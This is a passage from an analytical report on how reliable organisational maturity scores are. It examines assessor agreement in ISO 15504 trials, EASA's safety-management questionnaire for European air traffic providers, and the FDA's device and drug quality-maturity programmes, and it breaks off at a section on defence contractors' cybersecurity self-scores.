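Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997) carried out the first study of agreement under the revised draft, *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, at the French drug company Sanofi. Two assessors rated 40 cases in the company's IT departments, up to level 3. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.86 for the five attributes and 0.70 for the levels calculated from them. This time, merging ratings did not substantially improve agreement.

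Several things besides the new draft could explain these high values. The researchers used a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between neighbouring ratings as less serious than one between distant ratings. Both assessors were outsiders, so they could not disagree in the way an insider and an outsider might. They had also worked together before, and where they found the draft too vague they added practices of their own, which gave them a shared interpretation that two strangers would not have had.

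The plain percentage of identical ratings was lower at Sanofi than at the aircraft maker. It averaged about 71% at Sanofi, according to *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments* (El Emam, Simon and colleagues, 1998), a later analysis of the same assessments. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Sanofi assessors rated five broad attributes, while the aircraft maker's rated up to 21 narrower practices per case. Still, the evidence that the revision improved agreement is weak.

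El Emam and Jung asked the lead assessors where they had trouble in 57 assessments under the revised draft. Almost all said their team understood the four ratings. Yet in 44% of the assessments, they usually found it hard to tell "largely" from "partially", the boundary that decides whether a process passes. The figure was 25% for "fully" and "largely" and 21% for "partially" and "not".

At the aircraft maker, by contrast, assessors had mostly confused ratings on the same side of that boundary. The new wording may explain the difference. Under the first draft, a practice rated "partially" did little for its purpose and one rated "largely" mostly achieved it, which is a wide gap. Under the revised draft, assessors have to tell "some" achievement from "significant" achievement. El Emam and Jung recommend testing how much the final levels would change if assessors had confused "partially" with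 "largely".

Lead assessors were also less confident at the top of the scale. They were confident of judging consistently in at least 93% of the assessments for every attribute up to level 3, but in 70% to 74% for the level 4 and 5 attributes. That fits the complaints about high CMM ratings at the 2001 workshop. But these figures reflect the assessors' impressions, and El Emam mentions an earlier trial in which measured agreement was higher for more capable processes.

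### The cost of settling disagreements

After rating separately, the two Sanofi assessors met to agree on a final rating and recorded how long this took. For processes that span a whole department, such as providing skilled staff, they spent about 70 person-minutes per case when their agreement was average. They needed roughly 25 minutes less for each additional attribute on which they already agreed. For processes within a single project, they spent about 38 minutes, and the amount of disagreement made no clear difference to the time.

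The exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from one pair of assessors and only ten department-wide cases. But it makes sense that assessors take longer to agree on department-wide processes, since a claim about how a whole department works is easier to dispute than whether one project has a plan. Gathering more evidence did not guarantee agreement. The assessors had spent more time gathering evidence on the cases where they then disagreed more, perhaps because they already felt unsure about them.

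The agreed rating is probably better than either assessor's own, since one of them may have missed or misunderstood something. But a company that receives only the agreed rating cannot tell whether the assessors initially gave the same rating or were two steps apart.

### Untrained staff with different evidence

In all these trials the assessors sat in the same interviews and read the same documents. El Emam explains that separate interviews would have cost much more, and that interviewees might have learned from the first assessor what to tell the second. In ordinary use, two assessment teams would choose their own questions and gather different facts. The trials leave out this source of disagreement, so two complete assessments of the same company would probably agree less than the kappas suggest.

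Staff who score their own organisation also start from different facts, because each knows a different part of it. Many lack training and practice as well. Practice seems to matter even among trained people. El Emam, Simon and colleagues cite a study in which people who had taken the course but never carried out an assessment gave substantially different ratings from people who had carried out at least one.

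*Evaluating a quantitative IT maturity self-assessment approach* (Johansson, Eckerstein and Malmros, 2016) examined a self-assessment at a global company with about 600 IT staff. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 90 managers, analysts and other staff, and 92% responded. It covered three processes from ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services. They then interviewed three employees, read the process documents and checked what the company's software could do.

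The average scores were 3.6, 3.6 and 3.2 out of 5, but the interviews and documents supported lower scores, in places by about a full level. For example, the questionnaire score for the procedures for handling incidents, such as faults that users report, was 3.7, but the interviewees' comments implied about 2.7. Staff had probably judged their own team, although the question was about the whole IT organisation. Few of them knew ITIL's terminology, and some confused an "incident" with a "problem", which in ITIL means the underlying cause of incidents. One interviewee also suspected that people scored generously because they felt they were being evaluated themselves.

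The scoring rule may have widened the gap. Respondents rated their agreement with statements, for example that a process had clear roles. The researchers scored "neutral" as level 3 and did not count "don't know" answers. People with no firm opinion who chose "neutral" could therefore raise a level 2 organisation's average.

This evidence comes from one company, and no independent audit checked its scores. The three interviewees were also insiders, and asking them whether the questionnaire's scores matched reality may have invited criticism. The gap of up to one level is a rough estimate that may not apply elsewhere. The explanations for it are plausible, however, and most do not require anyone to be dishonest.

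With more than 80 respondents, random differences between individuals should largely have averaged out, but averaging cannot remove a mistake that most respondents share, such as misreading a term. A facilitated discussion, as in C2M2, might catch some of these mistakes if someone in the room knows what the terms mean. Without such a check, one firm could report level 2 and an equally mature firm level 3 because their staff understood the questions differently.

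## European air traffic providers' scores for safety management

Europe's air traffic providers also score themselves by questionnaire, but a national authority checks their answers, and they must reach set levels by fixed dates. These providers keep aircraft apart in the air and direct them at airports. The EU sets them binding targets for safety, the environment, capacity and cost. The only safety target is for the Effectiveness of Safety Management indicator, which grades the processes a provider uses to find and reduce risks.

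Until 2025 a panel of independent experts, the Performance Review Body, advised the European Commission on these targets. According to the panel's *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (2023), the indicator is meant to push providers to improve and to keep the other targets from harming safety, since a provider under pressure to lower costs or handle more flights might cut back on safety.

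The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes the questionnaire. The version it proposed for 2020 to 2024, in *Measurement of the safety key performance indicator and safety performance indicators* (2019), has 28 questions on five objectives: safety culture, safety policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the safety processes work) and promotion (training and communication). Providers choose one of four levels for each question.

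| Level | Name | State of the process |
|---|---|---|
| A | Informal arrangements | The organisation has not agreed on a process. Staff do the work irregularly, or it depends on who has the job. |
| B | Defined | The organisation has defined the process but does not yet fully document it or apply it consistently. |
| C | Managed | The organisation fully documents the process and applies it consistently. |
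| D | Assured | The organisation also has evidence that the process brings positive, measurable results. |

EASA adapted the questions from a standard by CANSO, the providers' trade association. That standard has a fifth level for international best practice, which EASA left out because it thought expecting every provider to reach that level was unrealistic.

### A question about safety culture

Besides the general definitions, each question has its own description of every level. The first question is about safety culture, and its descriptions run to a page and a half. In shortened form, EASA describes the levels like this:

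| Level | What the provider is like |
|---|---|
| A | Employees believe that following the rules will achieve safety. People see front-line staff as the main cause of accidents, and managers punish breaches. |
| B | Employees point out faults in the rules. Safety culture extends to support staff as well as operations. |
| C | The provider recognises that safety depends on the expertise of its staff and not just on rules. It consults them and respects difficult questions. It considers safety culture and organisational culture together but keeps them as separate concepts. |
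| D | The provider actively seeks out differing views on safety and prepares people for changes that may affect it. It manages safety culture and organisational culture as the same thing. |

Some distinctions between levels are hard to judge even with good evidence. Levels C and D differ partly in whether a provider treats its safety culture and its organisational culture as one concept or two, and two sensible people could easily disagree about that.

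EASA's guidance for the authorities is more concrete. One sign that a provider has not yet reached level C is that senior managers appear in the control room when there are delays but never during safety events. Other signs are that colleagues stigmatise people who keep raising safety concerns, and that managers use training as a punishment. An inspector could learn about these problems by talking to controllers, but a provider is unlikely to list them in the evidence it submits.

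### How the answers become a result

A provider may choose a level only if it meets every part of that level's description. If one or two parts are missing, it has to choose the level below. The lowest answer sets the level for the whole objective. EASA also proposed an overall score, in which levels A to D earn 1 to 4 points and the total becomes a percentage of the maximum.

The two results can look very different. Suppose a provider answers D to 27 questions and B to one question about safety culture. Its overall score is 110 out of 112 points, or 98%, but its safety culture is at level B, below the target of level C. In practice, under an earlier version of the questionnaire, four of the five highest-scoring providers still had one or two answers at the second of five levels.

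The overall score can also be calculated in more than one way. On its dashboard, the Performance Review Body counts a question as 1 if the answer meets the target and 0 if it does not. A provider that only just meets every target, with level D on the three risk-management questions and level C on the other 25, gets full marks under this rule but 78% under EASA's proposed rule. According to the *Annual Monitoring Report 2023*, Estonia's provider was at level D on all five objectives that year and scored 100. If the report used the dashboard's rule, a provider with mostly Cs could also have scored 100.

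### Desk reviews and inspections

The provider has to justify each answer and attach evidence. Its national supervisory authority, which oversees the provider year-round, then verifies the answers. The authority may interview the provider's staff, ask for more evidence or delegate the detailed work to a qualified outside body.

How thorough a check is depends on what the checkers look at. Dentchev's (2012) presentation, *EASA Standardisation Visits Commonalities with SMS Safety Surveys*, described three methods for EASA's own checks. In a "light" verification, EASA's team reads the available documents and clarifies points by phone. In a "trustful" one, it also relies on states' reports that they have corrected earlier faults. In a "thorough" one, which takes place during an inspection, the team works through checklists, interviews people face to face and looks at evidence.

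The presentation gives the frequency of these checks only for a related questionnaire on just culture, the principle that staff should be able to report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. For that questionnaire, EASA did the two kinds of desk review every year for all 44 states, but did the thorough check only in states where it had an inspection. It listed 13 inspections for 2012 and 14 for 2013, including follow-up visits. At that rate, each state would have been inspected at most about once every three years.

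A desk review can establish that a provider has a safety policy, a training plan or a procedure for investigating incidents. It can show much less reliably whether controllers feel able to question a manager. One solution is to tie a level to an easily checked fact. In an earlier five-level version, EASA's *Appendix 1 to GM45 SKPI Verification of ANSP EoSM by NSA/competent authority*, a provider could choose the fourth level for its safety culture only if it had carried out a formal safety culture survey. The same document also suggests that verifiers ask "Can you give examples of the situation?" and what obstacles the provider faces, but how useful the answers are depends on how candid the provider is.

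National authorities can draw on more than paperwork, because they inspect their providers as part of ordinary oversight. In an e-mail to the authorities, *2023 Safety KPA monitoring* (2024), the European Commission asked them to use what they had learned on these inspections when they validated the providers' answers. A conscientious authority could therefore catch a good deal of exaggeration without making a special visit.

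### How often checking changes a score

The best evidence that providers overrate themselves comes from a survey on which the EU based its indicator. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, had run such surveys since 2002. For its *2010/2011 ICAO EUR Region ATM Safety Framework Maturity Survey Report* (2011), it invited the air traffic providers and regulators of 53 states to score themselves. Some 85% of the providers and 77% of the regulators returned the questionnaire, and over 90% of those who replied also agreed to an interview.

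According to EUROCONTROL, some "mature" states scored themselves with a deep understanding of their strengths and weaknesses. Others gave themselves the scores they thought they should have, or would like to have, although they did not always meet the requirements. After the interviews, these organisations were "often required to change their scores to reflect reality".

This suggests a bias that makes comparisons particularly unreliable. If weaker organisations overrate themselves more, their self-assessed scores will be too close to those of the strong ones, and some may be higher. But EUROCONTROL's reasoning is partly circular, because it treats wishful scoring as a sign of immaturity. EUROCONTROL also doesn't report how many organisations changed their scores, or by how much.

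EUROCONTROL adds that such cases are "practically always detected", at the latest in the interview. It could not have known this, because the interviewers had no way to count the exaggerations they missed.

The EU's current procedure should produce the missing figures. For the 2023 results, the Commission asked authorities to send the providers' original answers by 1 February 2024 and the validated ones by 1 June. The second file had to contain the authority's comments, any corrections and the final level for each question. Officials could compare the two files to work out what share of answers changed, in which direction and in which countries.

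No such before-and-after figures seem to have been published. The safety chapters of the Performance Review Body's 2023 advice and of its report on 2018 contain none, although the Body also publishes more detailed safety annexes. Providers' announcements don't help either. LVNL's *Effectiveness of Safety Management* page states that the company reached its targets in 2021 and maintained them in 2022, and that the Dutch authority validated its answers, but not whether the authority changed any of them.

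Even if the Commission published the corrections, they would be hard to interpret. Under EASA's proposal, authorities should lower an answer that an inspection shows to be too high, but they should not raise one as a result of oversight. Suppose ten providers are all truly at level C on some question. Six answer C, two answer D, which is too high, and two answer B, which is too low. The errors balance out, but if the authorities correct only the two Ds, every recorded correction will be downwards and providers will appear to overrate themselves. The verified levels will also be too low on average.

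The instruction to choose the lower level when in doubt has a similar effect. A provider that follows it strictly may score lower than an equally good one that doesn't. These choices are reasonable for a safety regulator, since an undeserved high score is more dangerous than an undeserved low one, but they make the scores less useful for ranking providers.

### National authorities may differ in strictness

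Each national authority verifies the provider or providers in its own country, so a strict authority could make a good provider look worse than a mediocre one elsewhere. The SPICE study at the aircraft maker found that even trained assessors in the same interviews could differ widely on some processes, and the national authorities look at different providers. EASA acknowledged in its proposal that the authorities might need to coordinate better to get "consistent and comparable results at European level".

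The regulators in the EU's air traffic scheme also rated themselves in EUROCONTROL's survey. Twenty-six of them put themselves at the lowest level on at least one question, compared with only four providers, and in the vast majority of countries the provider's score was higher than the regulator's. The two groups answered different questionnaires, so this doesn't establish that the regulators were worse at their job, and EUROCONTROL suggested that they might simply be more conservative. But it also reported that a shortage of qualified and experienced staff was affecting regulators in particular, which would make it harder for them to check a provider's answers.

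The problem persisted in 2018, when authorities still had targets of their own. The Performance Review Body's *PRB Monitoring Report 2018* (2019) names several countries below the target of level C, including Bulgaria, Hungary, Denmark and Portugal. Belgium was still at level A on one objective. From 2020 the indicator covered only providers, so the public could no longer use it to judge the authorities that checked them.

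The EUROCONTROL survey's questions for regulators followed eight elements of safety oversight defined by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, which also audits states on them. States answer the same questions that ICAO later audits, but only ICAO's findings set the published score, so a state cannot raise its score by exaggerating unless it misleads the auditors. Because one organisation audits every state, there is also less room for strictness to vary by country, though individual audit teams may still differ. Comparing states' own answers with ICAO's findings would directly measure how far states overrate themselves, which the published score alone does not show.

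### Results against the targets

The EU set no Union-wide safety targets for 2012 to 2014. It has since adopted three sets, each for the end of a five-year period. The Performance Review Board's *SES Performance and Charging Scheme* page lists the current targets.

| To reach by the end of | Risk management | Safety culture | Policy, assurance and promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | D | C | D |
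| 2024 | D | C | C |
| 2029 | D | C | C |

By the end of 2019, 28 of 31 providers had met their targets. The Performance Review Body concluded that the targets were realistic but some were too easy. Most providers had already reached the safety culture target in the first year. A target that nearly everyone meets straight away gives providers little reason to improve, and a customer or regulator can't use it to tell them apart.

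The next questionnaire was substantially different. In 2022, 18 of 36 providers were at level D for risk management, more than they had planned for that year. The other 18 were one level below. Eight of them needed to improve on all three risk-management questions, so the remaining ten fell short on only one or two. Eleven of these 18 had already reached all their other targets.

The number of providers that meet the target can change a lot when verifiers change their minds about a few answers. The Performance Review Body expected every provider to meet the targets by 2024, but warned in a footnote that failing "one small part of one question" would be enough to miss a target. A year later, in *Single European Sky annual monitoring highlights persistent capacity shortages* (2024), the European Commission called safety performance strong and expected "most" providers, rather than all, to meet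 their targets by the end of 2024.

Scores are also hard to compare over time because the questions keep changing. The *Annual Monitoring Report 2023* advises against directly comparing levels from before and after the 2020 revision. The target for safety policy went from D to C at that point, but the EU did not necessarily relax it, because D was the fourth of five levels before the revision and is now the highest of four.

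For 2025 to 2029, EASA's working group proposed another new questionnaire, based on a CANSO standard. The Performance Review Body and EASA compared that standard with the old questions and judged it more demanding. They assumed that an average provider would start the new period one level lower than it had ended the last one. A provider could therefore drop from C to B without getting any worse, then improve over five years and return to C, and comparing its scores at the end of each period would not show the improvement.

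So even a provider that only tracks its own progress can't assume that a constant bias in its scores will cancel out once the questions change. There were good reasons for the revisions. For example, the old questionnaire did not specifically cover human performance, although the regulations did.

### Documented, operating and effective

Levels A to D reflect both whether a process exists on paper and whether it works. As under C2M2, a provider whose staff do excellent work without written procedures gets a low level. A provider whose staff consistently follow an excellent manual, but to little effect, could be at level C.

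Aviation authorities have another tool that makes these distinctions explicit. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) is for inspectors, who can combine visits, meetings and desk reviews. The Romanian CAA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2026), a form from that country's civil aviation authority, asks for evidence of four things:

- The organisation has documented the process.
- The process suits the organisation's size, complexity and risks.
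- People use it, and it produces some output.
- It achieves its purpose and makes operations safer.

A hazard-reporting form does nothing for safety if nobody reads the reports, even if the form is in the manual, is simple enough for a small organisation, and staff fill it in regularly. A desk review will usually show whether the form exists, but to find out whether it is effective, an inspector has to follow some of the reported hazards and see what managers did about them.

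EASA's working group proposed aligning the verification of providers' answers with this tool, starting in 2025, so that officials could compare the answers with what EASA learns through its own oversight. The comparison could show how far providers overrate themselves and which countries' authorities let them do so. It would work best if EASA's inspectors formed their view before seeing a provider's answers, because they might otherwise be inclined to confirm those answers.

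### Whether the scores predict incidents

The safety chapters of the Performance Review Body's two reports do not test whether providers with higher scores have fewer incidents. The report on 2018 presents scores and incidents side by side for Europe as a whole. Providers' safety-management scores rose that year. The number of accidents and serious incidents related to air traffic management also rose slightly, but had been roughly stable over time.

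This is hardly evidence against the scores. Air traffic management contributed to only one of the four accidents in 2018, and only indirectly. That accident involved turbulence, and nobody died. With so few accidents, even a large difference in safety between providers would take many years to detect.

Less serious events are more promising because they are more frequent than accidents. EASA's proposal includes rates for runway incursions, where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be, and for cases where aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Both rates are relative to the amount of traffic, so a provider does not look dangerous merely because it is busy.

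These incident rates depend on reporting, which good safety management encourages. EASA's earlier guidance lists more employee reports as something to expect at the fourth level, and providers told EUROCONTROL that more frequent reporting might mean their safety culture had improved. A provider may therefore record more incidents even as it becomes safer, while one whose staff are afraid to report may look excellent. Providers also classify the severity of their own incidents, and only incidents above a certain severity count towards individual providers' rates. A provider that scores itself generously on the questionnaire might also understate the severity of its incidents, which would create a spurious link between high scores and low incident rates.

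Automatic recording would partly solve the problem, because software can detect that two aircraft came too close even if no controller reports it. The proposal has a separate indicator for whether providers use such systems. Even with perfect incident data, the scoring rules would create some correlation between scores and incidents, because a provider can claim level D only if it has evidence of positive results. A fair test would have to check whether this year's scores predict next year's incidents better than this year's incidents do.

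## Medical device makers and the FDA's quality appraisals

American medical device makers can volunteer to be appraised by a trained team, rather than scoring themselves as Europe's air traffic providers do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these companies, helped set up the scheme because it wanted more information than its inspections provided. An inspection checks whether a factory follows the regulations, and two factories can both pass even if one makes far more faulty devices.

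In 2011 the FDA launched an initiative called the Case for Quality to get manufacturers to aim for more than compliance. According to the FDA's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results*, manufacturers and regulators focused on compliance at the expense of quality and rarely had useful discussions about quality with hospitals and patients. Buyers also had no comparable data on quality, so they could not reward the better manufacturers.

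The FDA worked on a solution with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership between government and industry. After the consultancy Deloitte compared 22 frameworks, the FDA and MDIC chose CMMI, the successor to the Capability Maturity Model. The FDA immediately heard complaints, so it asked the Defense Department and several companies about their experience. It learned that suppliers who need a certain CMMI level adopt practices just to get it. Rigorous appraisals also led companies to spend their time producing documents for the appraisers.

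The FDA therefore required no particular level when it started a pilot in January 2018. It also withheld the appraisers' questions and the details of the model, whereas bidders for defence contracts in 1987 were to receive the questions in advance. The secrecy didn't last, because the CMMI Institute soon began pairing new participants with experienced ones who could tell them what to expect. The pilot became a permanent scheme in May 2021, according to MDIC's *Voluntary Improvement Program (VIP)* page.

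### How an appraisal works

A company applies for one manufacturing site at a time, and the FDA checks whether the site has a good compliance record. Some sites without a record, such as makers of components, can also join under the FDA's guidance on the programme, *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023). ISACA, the professional association that owns the CMMI Institute, organises the appraisal and assigns the lead appraiser. The company pays for the appraisal, which cost less than $80,000 in the pilot. Participants put the cost of a traditional inspection or audit at $140,000 to $350,000.

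The first appraisal covers 11 areas, including planning, version control, leadership and the use of measurements. The pilot left out product design, suppliers and servicing. It also left out CMMI's risk management area, partly because the FDA already examines risk assessments when it reviews a product. A high score is therefore no evidence that a company designs safe devices or chooses reliable suppliers.

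The team has at least two members and usually spends five days with the company, mostly talking with staff. ISACA's *MDDAP Appraisal Team Member (ATM) Playbook* (2023) allows the company's employees to make up as much as half the team. A team of two could therefore pair an outsider with an insider, as happened at the British aircraft maker in the SPICE trials. The appraisals are not always independent audits, although the FDA calls them third-party appraisals.

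The team rates each practice "satisfied" (90%), "partially satisfied" (40%) or "deficient" (0%). The maximum is 90% because the team sees only a sample of the company's work. An area's score is the average across its practices, so an area with four satisfied practices and one partially satisfied one gets 80%. If the team had judged the fifth practice slightly more generously, the score would have been 90%.

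One team member drafts the ratings for each area, and the whole team then agrees on the final ones. Researchers can't calculate kappa from these because it requires two independent ratings of the same practice. The team must destroy its notes afterwards, which probably makes staff more candid but prevents anyone from rating the same evidence again.

Before finalising the results, the team shows them to the staff, who may offer more evidence. This can correct mistakes, but it probably also raises scores somewhat, because staff have more reason to dispute a rating that is too low than one that is too high.

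### What the FDA sees and what it offers

The FDA receives a score for each area, with the company's name and the site's location, while ISACA keeps the detailed results. In return, participants get some regulatory relief, including faster reviews, mainly for high-risk devices that need FDA approval before they go on sale.

| | Pilot | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | The FDA skipped them. | The FDA may consider the appraisal when it plans inspections. |
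| Review of a change in manufacturing (normally 30 days) | Target of 5 business days | Target of 10 calendar days if the change improves quality |
| Review of a move to another site (normally 180 days) | Target of 10 business days | Target of 25 calendar days |

The FDA kept its right to inspect a site if it suspected a safety problem. It sometimes missed its own targets. It reviewed 66% of 98 manufacturing changes within five business days, and its first three reviews of site moves took 95, 23 and 13 days.

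Companies that took part in the pilot and shared their data received this relief whatever their scores. A site therefore had much less reason to coach its staff than a software supplier that needed level 3 to win a contract. The 2023 guidance weakens this protection a little by offering the benefits to sites with "sustained or improved capabilities and performance". Managers may also suspect that a low score will bring an inspector sooner.

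The programme issues no rating or certificate, and its appraisers do not assign maturity levels. Its scores would also be a poor basis for a ranking, because from the second year on only three areas are compulsory and the company chooses the others to suit its business goals. In the pilot, sites often dropped areas they had done well in and added ones they wanted to improve. A site with an average of 55% may have chosen harder areas than a site with 80%.

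Even scores for different areas within one site are hard to compare. On the pilot's charts, 90% for version control and 35% for the use of measurements both meant that a site satisfied everything up to level 2. The percentages differed because the model has five levels of practices for measurement but only two for version control.

Some companies used the scores to compare their own factories and copy practices from the best. This is more reasonable, since the first appraisals cover the same areas, although different teams may have rated the factories. But a hospital choosing between two manufacturers still lacks comparable data, the problem that worried the FDA at the start.

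### Pilot results

The FDA's results run to June 2019, when 46 sites were active. They belonged to at most 23 companies, and only six of the sites were small manufacturers. Appraisers had carried out 40 first appraisals and 11 one-year follow-ups. MDIC (2019) invited public comments on the results on the FDA's behalf.

Of 236 appraisal participants who answered a survey, 85% thought that the appraisal directly helped to improve product quality, and none reported a negative experience. *CDRH's Case for Quality and CMMI* (Lear and Kaplan, 2022), written by two ISACA employees, reports similar answers from 305 people in 2021. But the CMMI Institute, which conducted the pilot's survey, also sold the appraisals. Many respondents must also have been colleagues at the same site, so the survey covered far fewer than 236 independent experiences. It is good evidence that participants found the process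 useful, but weak evidence that their devices became better.

The follow-up appraisals generally found higher scores. One site's score for governance, meaning how senior managers support improvement, rose from 31% to 61%. Improvement is a plausible explanation, since the site knew its weaknesses and had a year to work on them. But scores that are low partly by chance tend to rise the next time, and sites could choose which areas to have reappraised. Lead appraisers also advise the site every quarter, so one who returns the next year is partly judging the results of their own advice.

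Companies also reported fewer defects, higher production and large savings. The FDA calculated that 882 high-risk patients received treatment because it had reviewed manufacturing changes 21 days faster. That benefit came from quicker reviews, which the FDA might have achieved without measuring anyone's maturity. The results include no comparison group of similar factories that got quick reviews but no appraisal, or neither, so they can't separate the effect of the appraisals from that of the quicker reviews.

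All the sites were volunteers with good compliance records. Five had withdrawn by June 2019, one because it saw limited value in the regulatory relief and the others mostly because they had more urgent business. The results therefore describe companies that were already doing fairly well and wanted to improve. Medtech Insight's *FDA Mulls Variant CMMI Maturity Model Program For 'Struggling' Device Companies* reports that the FDA later considered a version for firms with worse records. Including such firms would have better tested whether the appraisals can distinguish good manufacturers from bad ones.

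The pilot did produce one useful finding about the industry as a whole. Device makers must have a system for investigating faults and preventing them from recurring, and the appraisals suggested that companies ran these systems more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems. The FDA could learn this from the pattern across many sites even if any one site's score was unreliable.

### Checking appraisals against inspections

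The FDA inspects factories itself, so it could test whether sites with low appraisal scores also do worse in inspections. The pilot provided hardly any data for this. Inspectors visited two sites because nobody had told them to skip the routine inspection, and investigated possible safety problems in three other cases. They found no violations in any of the five.

This is reassuring, but every site had passed an earlier check of its compliance record. Even if one in five such sites would normally fail, five inspections in a row would find nothing 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The FDA also did not report the inspected sites' appraisal scores. And because it skipped routine inspections in the pilot, it did not collect most of the data that could have shown whether an appraisal is an adequate substitute for an inspection.

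The published results contain no self-assessed scores either, so they can't show whether device makers overrate themselves. The FDA's work on drugs comes closer to answering that question.

### Drug evidence: plants that scored themselves

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) is developing a separate scheme for drug manufacturers, called Quality Management Maturity (QMM), mainly to prevent shortages. In *CDER's Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program*, Harouaka (2025) attributes 40% of the new drug shortages in 2022 and 2023 to quality or manufacturing problems. The FDA believes that buyers do too little to reward reliable plants.

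Unlike the device programme, QMM was originally meant to produce ratings that buyers could use. In a poll at an FDA workshop, 99% of more than 400 people agreed that buyers should consider a plant's maturity. Some plants in the first pilots said they might use the scores to choose suppliers or audit them less often.

Maguire, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs*, describe two pilots that ran from October 2020 to March 2022. One covered eight foreign plants that make active ingredients, and the other covered seven American plants that make finished drugs. Only the American plants scored themselves first, on 24 questions with five levels each. Assessors from a consulting firm then discussed the answers with the plants by video and gave their own scores.

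One question was about how a plant listens to customers and patients. At level 1, the plant treats them courteously and deals with complaints. At level 3, it also runs surveys and looks for the root causes of complaints. Level 5 requires artificial intelligence and advanced analytics, so a small plant without them could not reach that level, even if it responded well to its few complaints.

In *CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilots*, Maguire (2022) shows an extract from one plant's report with both sets of scores for nine items.

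| Plant's own score | Assessors gave 3 | Assessors gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 item | 0 items |
| 3 | 5 items | 2 items |
| 4 | 0 items | 1 item |

The plant and the assessors agreed on six of the nine items, and the assessors scored the other three one level higher than the plant had. The plant's average was 3.0 and the assessors' was 3.3, so there is no sign here that the plant overrated itself. There is no good evidence that it underrated itself either, because three disagreements would all go the same way by chance 25% of the time. Kappa is only 0.25, but with nine items it is very imprecise.

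The agreement may also be partly artificial, because the assessors considered the plant's own scores when deciding on theirs. An assessor who sees that a plant has given itself a 3 may need a strong reason to give it a 2. In *Quality Management Maturity Domestic Pilot Industry Perspective*, Nelson Webb of Procter & Gamble, which took part in the pilot, called the two sets of scores "well calibrated" and credited the clear questionnaire. He may be right, but his presentation gives no figures, and the assessors' knowledge of the self-scores could also have produced the agreement.

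The seven plants should have produced up to 168 pairs of scores (7 × 24), of which the FDA's example contains nine. Maguire and colleagues do not summarise the rest. Publishing them would show whether these plants tended to overrate themselves, although some of the difference would still be hidden because the assessors knew the self-scores. The plants had volunteered, had clean records and gained nothing from a high score, so plants competing for customers might well rate themselves more generously.

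### Drug evidence: agreement between assessors

In the first pilots, at least two assessors rated each plant and discussed any differing scores until they agreed. Maguire and colleagues found that assessors sometimes struggled with the scoring guide, and warned that its complicated descriptions could make scores subjective. They also wanted a more systematic way to settle disagreements. Their article does not report how often assessors disagreed, so readers cannot tell from it how inconsistent the scoring was.

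*FDA officials reflect on quality maturity model, quality metrics* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that all 15 plants scored at least 3 out of 5 overall. That could reflect good plants, generous assessors or both. The two pilots used different questions and consulting firms, so the FDA could not compare the American plants directly with the foreign ones.

For a new trial in 2024, the FDA used one standard set of questions at nine plants. Harouaka reports their scores in five areas without naming the plants. The table shows each plant's simple average across the five areas.

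| Plant | Average | Lowest area | Highest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4.62 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| F | 4.46 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| B | 4.36 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| C | 4.06 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| D | 3.98 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| H | 3.74 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| I | 3.68 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| A | 2.84 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| G | 2.40 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The FDA concluded in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the assessment clearly distinguished between plants. This is convincing for the plants at the extremes. Plant E scored more than two levels above plant G, and assessors would have to differ enormously in strictness to produce such a gap. But C scored only 0.08 above D, and H only 0.06 above I. Those gaps are too small to justify choosing one plant over the other unless the buyer knows how much a second team's scores would have differed. The order also depends on the scoring rule, since plant D ranks fifth by its average score but third by the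 score for its lowest area.

A plant that scored high in one area usually scored high in the others (Cronbach's alpha was 0.98), but this could also happen if some teams scored more strictly than others.

According to Eglovitch (2026), in *QMM*, an FDA official said in April 2026 that the agency needed to simplify parts of the scoring guide to reduce inconsistencies between assessors. Because the FDA uses teams of three, it could easily measure these inconsistencies by having each assessor write down a score before the discussion, as in the SPICE trials. To find out whether whole teams differ in strictness, though, two teams would have to assess the same plant separately.

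### Precertifying software companies

The FDA went furthest in relying on judgements of whole companies with its Software Precertification pilot. It planned to assess developers of medical software as organisations, and to let those with excellent records and good processes sell lower-risk products after a shorter review or none. *While You Were Away* (Mullen, 2018) mentions the pilot among several that the agency had recently announced.

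The pilot ended in 2022, and the FDA concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation. American law requires the agency to judge devices, so it couldn't substitute confidence in a company for evidence about its product.

There is a good reason for that besides the law. A company-wide score gives a careless software team the same advantage as an excellent one, as it did when suppliers advertised a company-wide CMM level. The device programme avoids much of this risk because it appraises individual sites. It also requires less trust, because the FDA still reviews each product and relies on the appraisal mainly for information about manufacturing controls.

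### The programmes in 2026

QMM is still a prototype. In February 2026, during the second year of trials, the FDA invited up to nine more plants to volunteer for a third year by 13 April. Three CDER employees were to assess each plant, none from the office that inspects plants for compliance. Each plant was to receive its scores and suggestions for improvement, and to discuss its progress with the FDA about six months later. Citeline's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* had reported in early 2024 that companies questioned the scheme's direction and thought better ways to predict quality were emerging.

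The FDA's *Voluntary Improvement Program* page still listed the programme in August 2026. This is only weak evidence of how active the programme was, because the page's latest update was from September 2023 and part of the text still called the guidance a draft, although it had been finalised.

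## US defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

The drug and device makers in the FDA's programmes had volunteered, and they gained little from a high score. By contrast, American defence contractors that handle sensitive military information, such as the drawings for an aircraft part, must score their own cybersecurity and post the result to a Pentagon database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A contractor that posts a false score risks a fraud suit. Government assessors also score some contractors on the same scale, so in a few cases we can compare a company's own score with an outsider's.

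### From 110 down to −203

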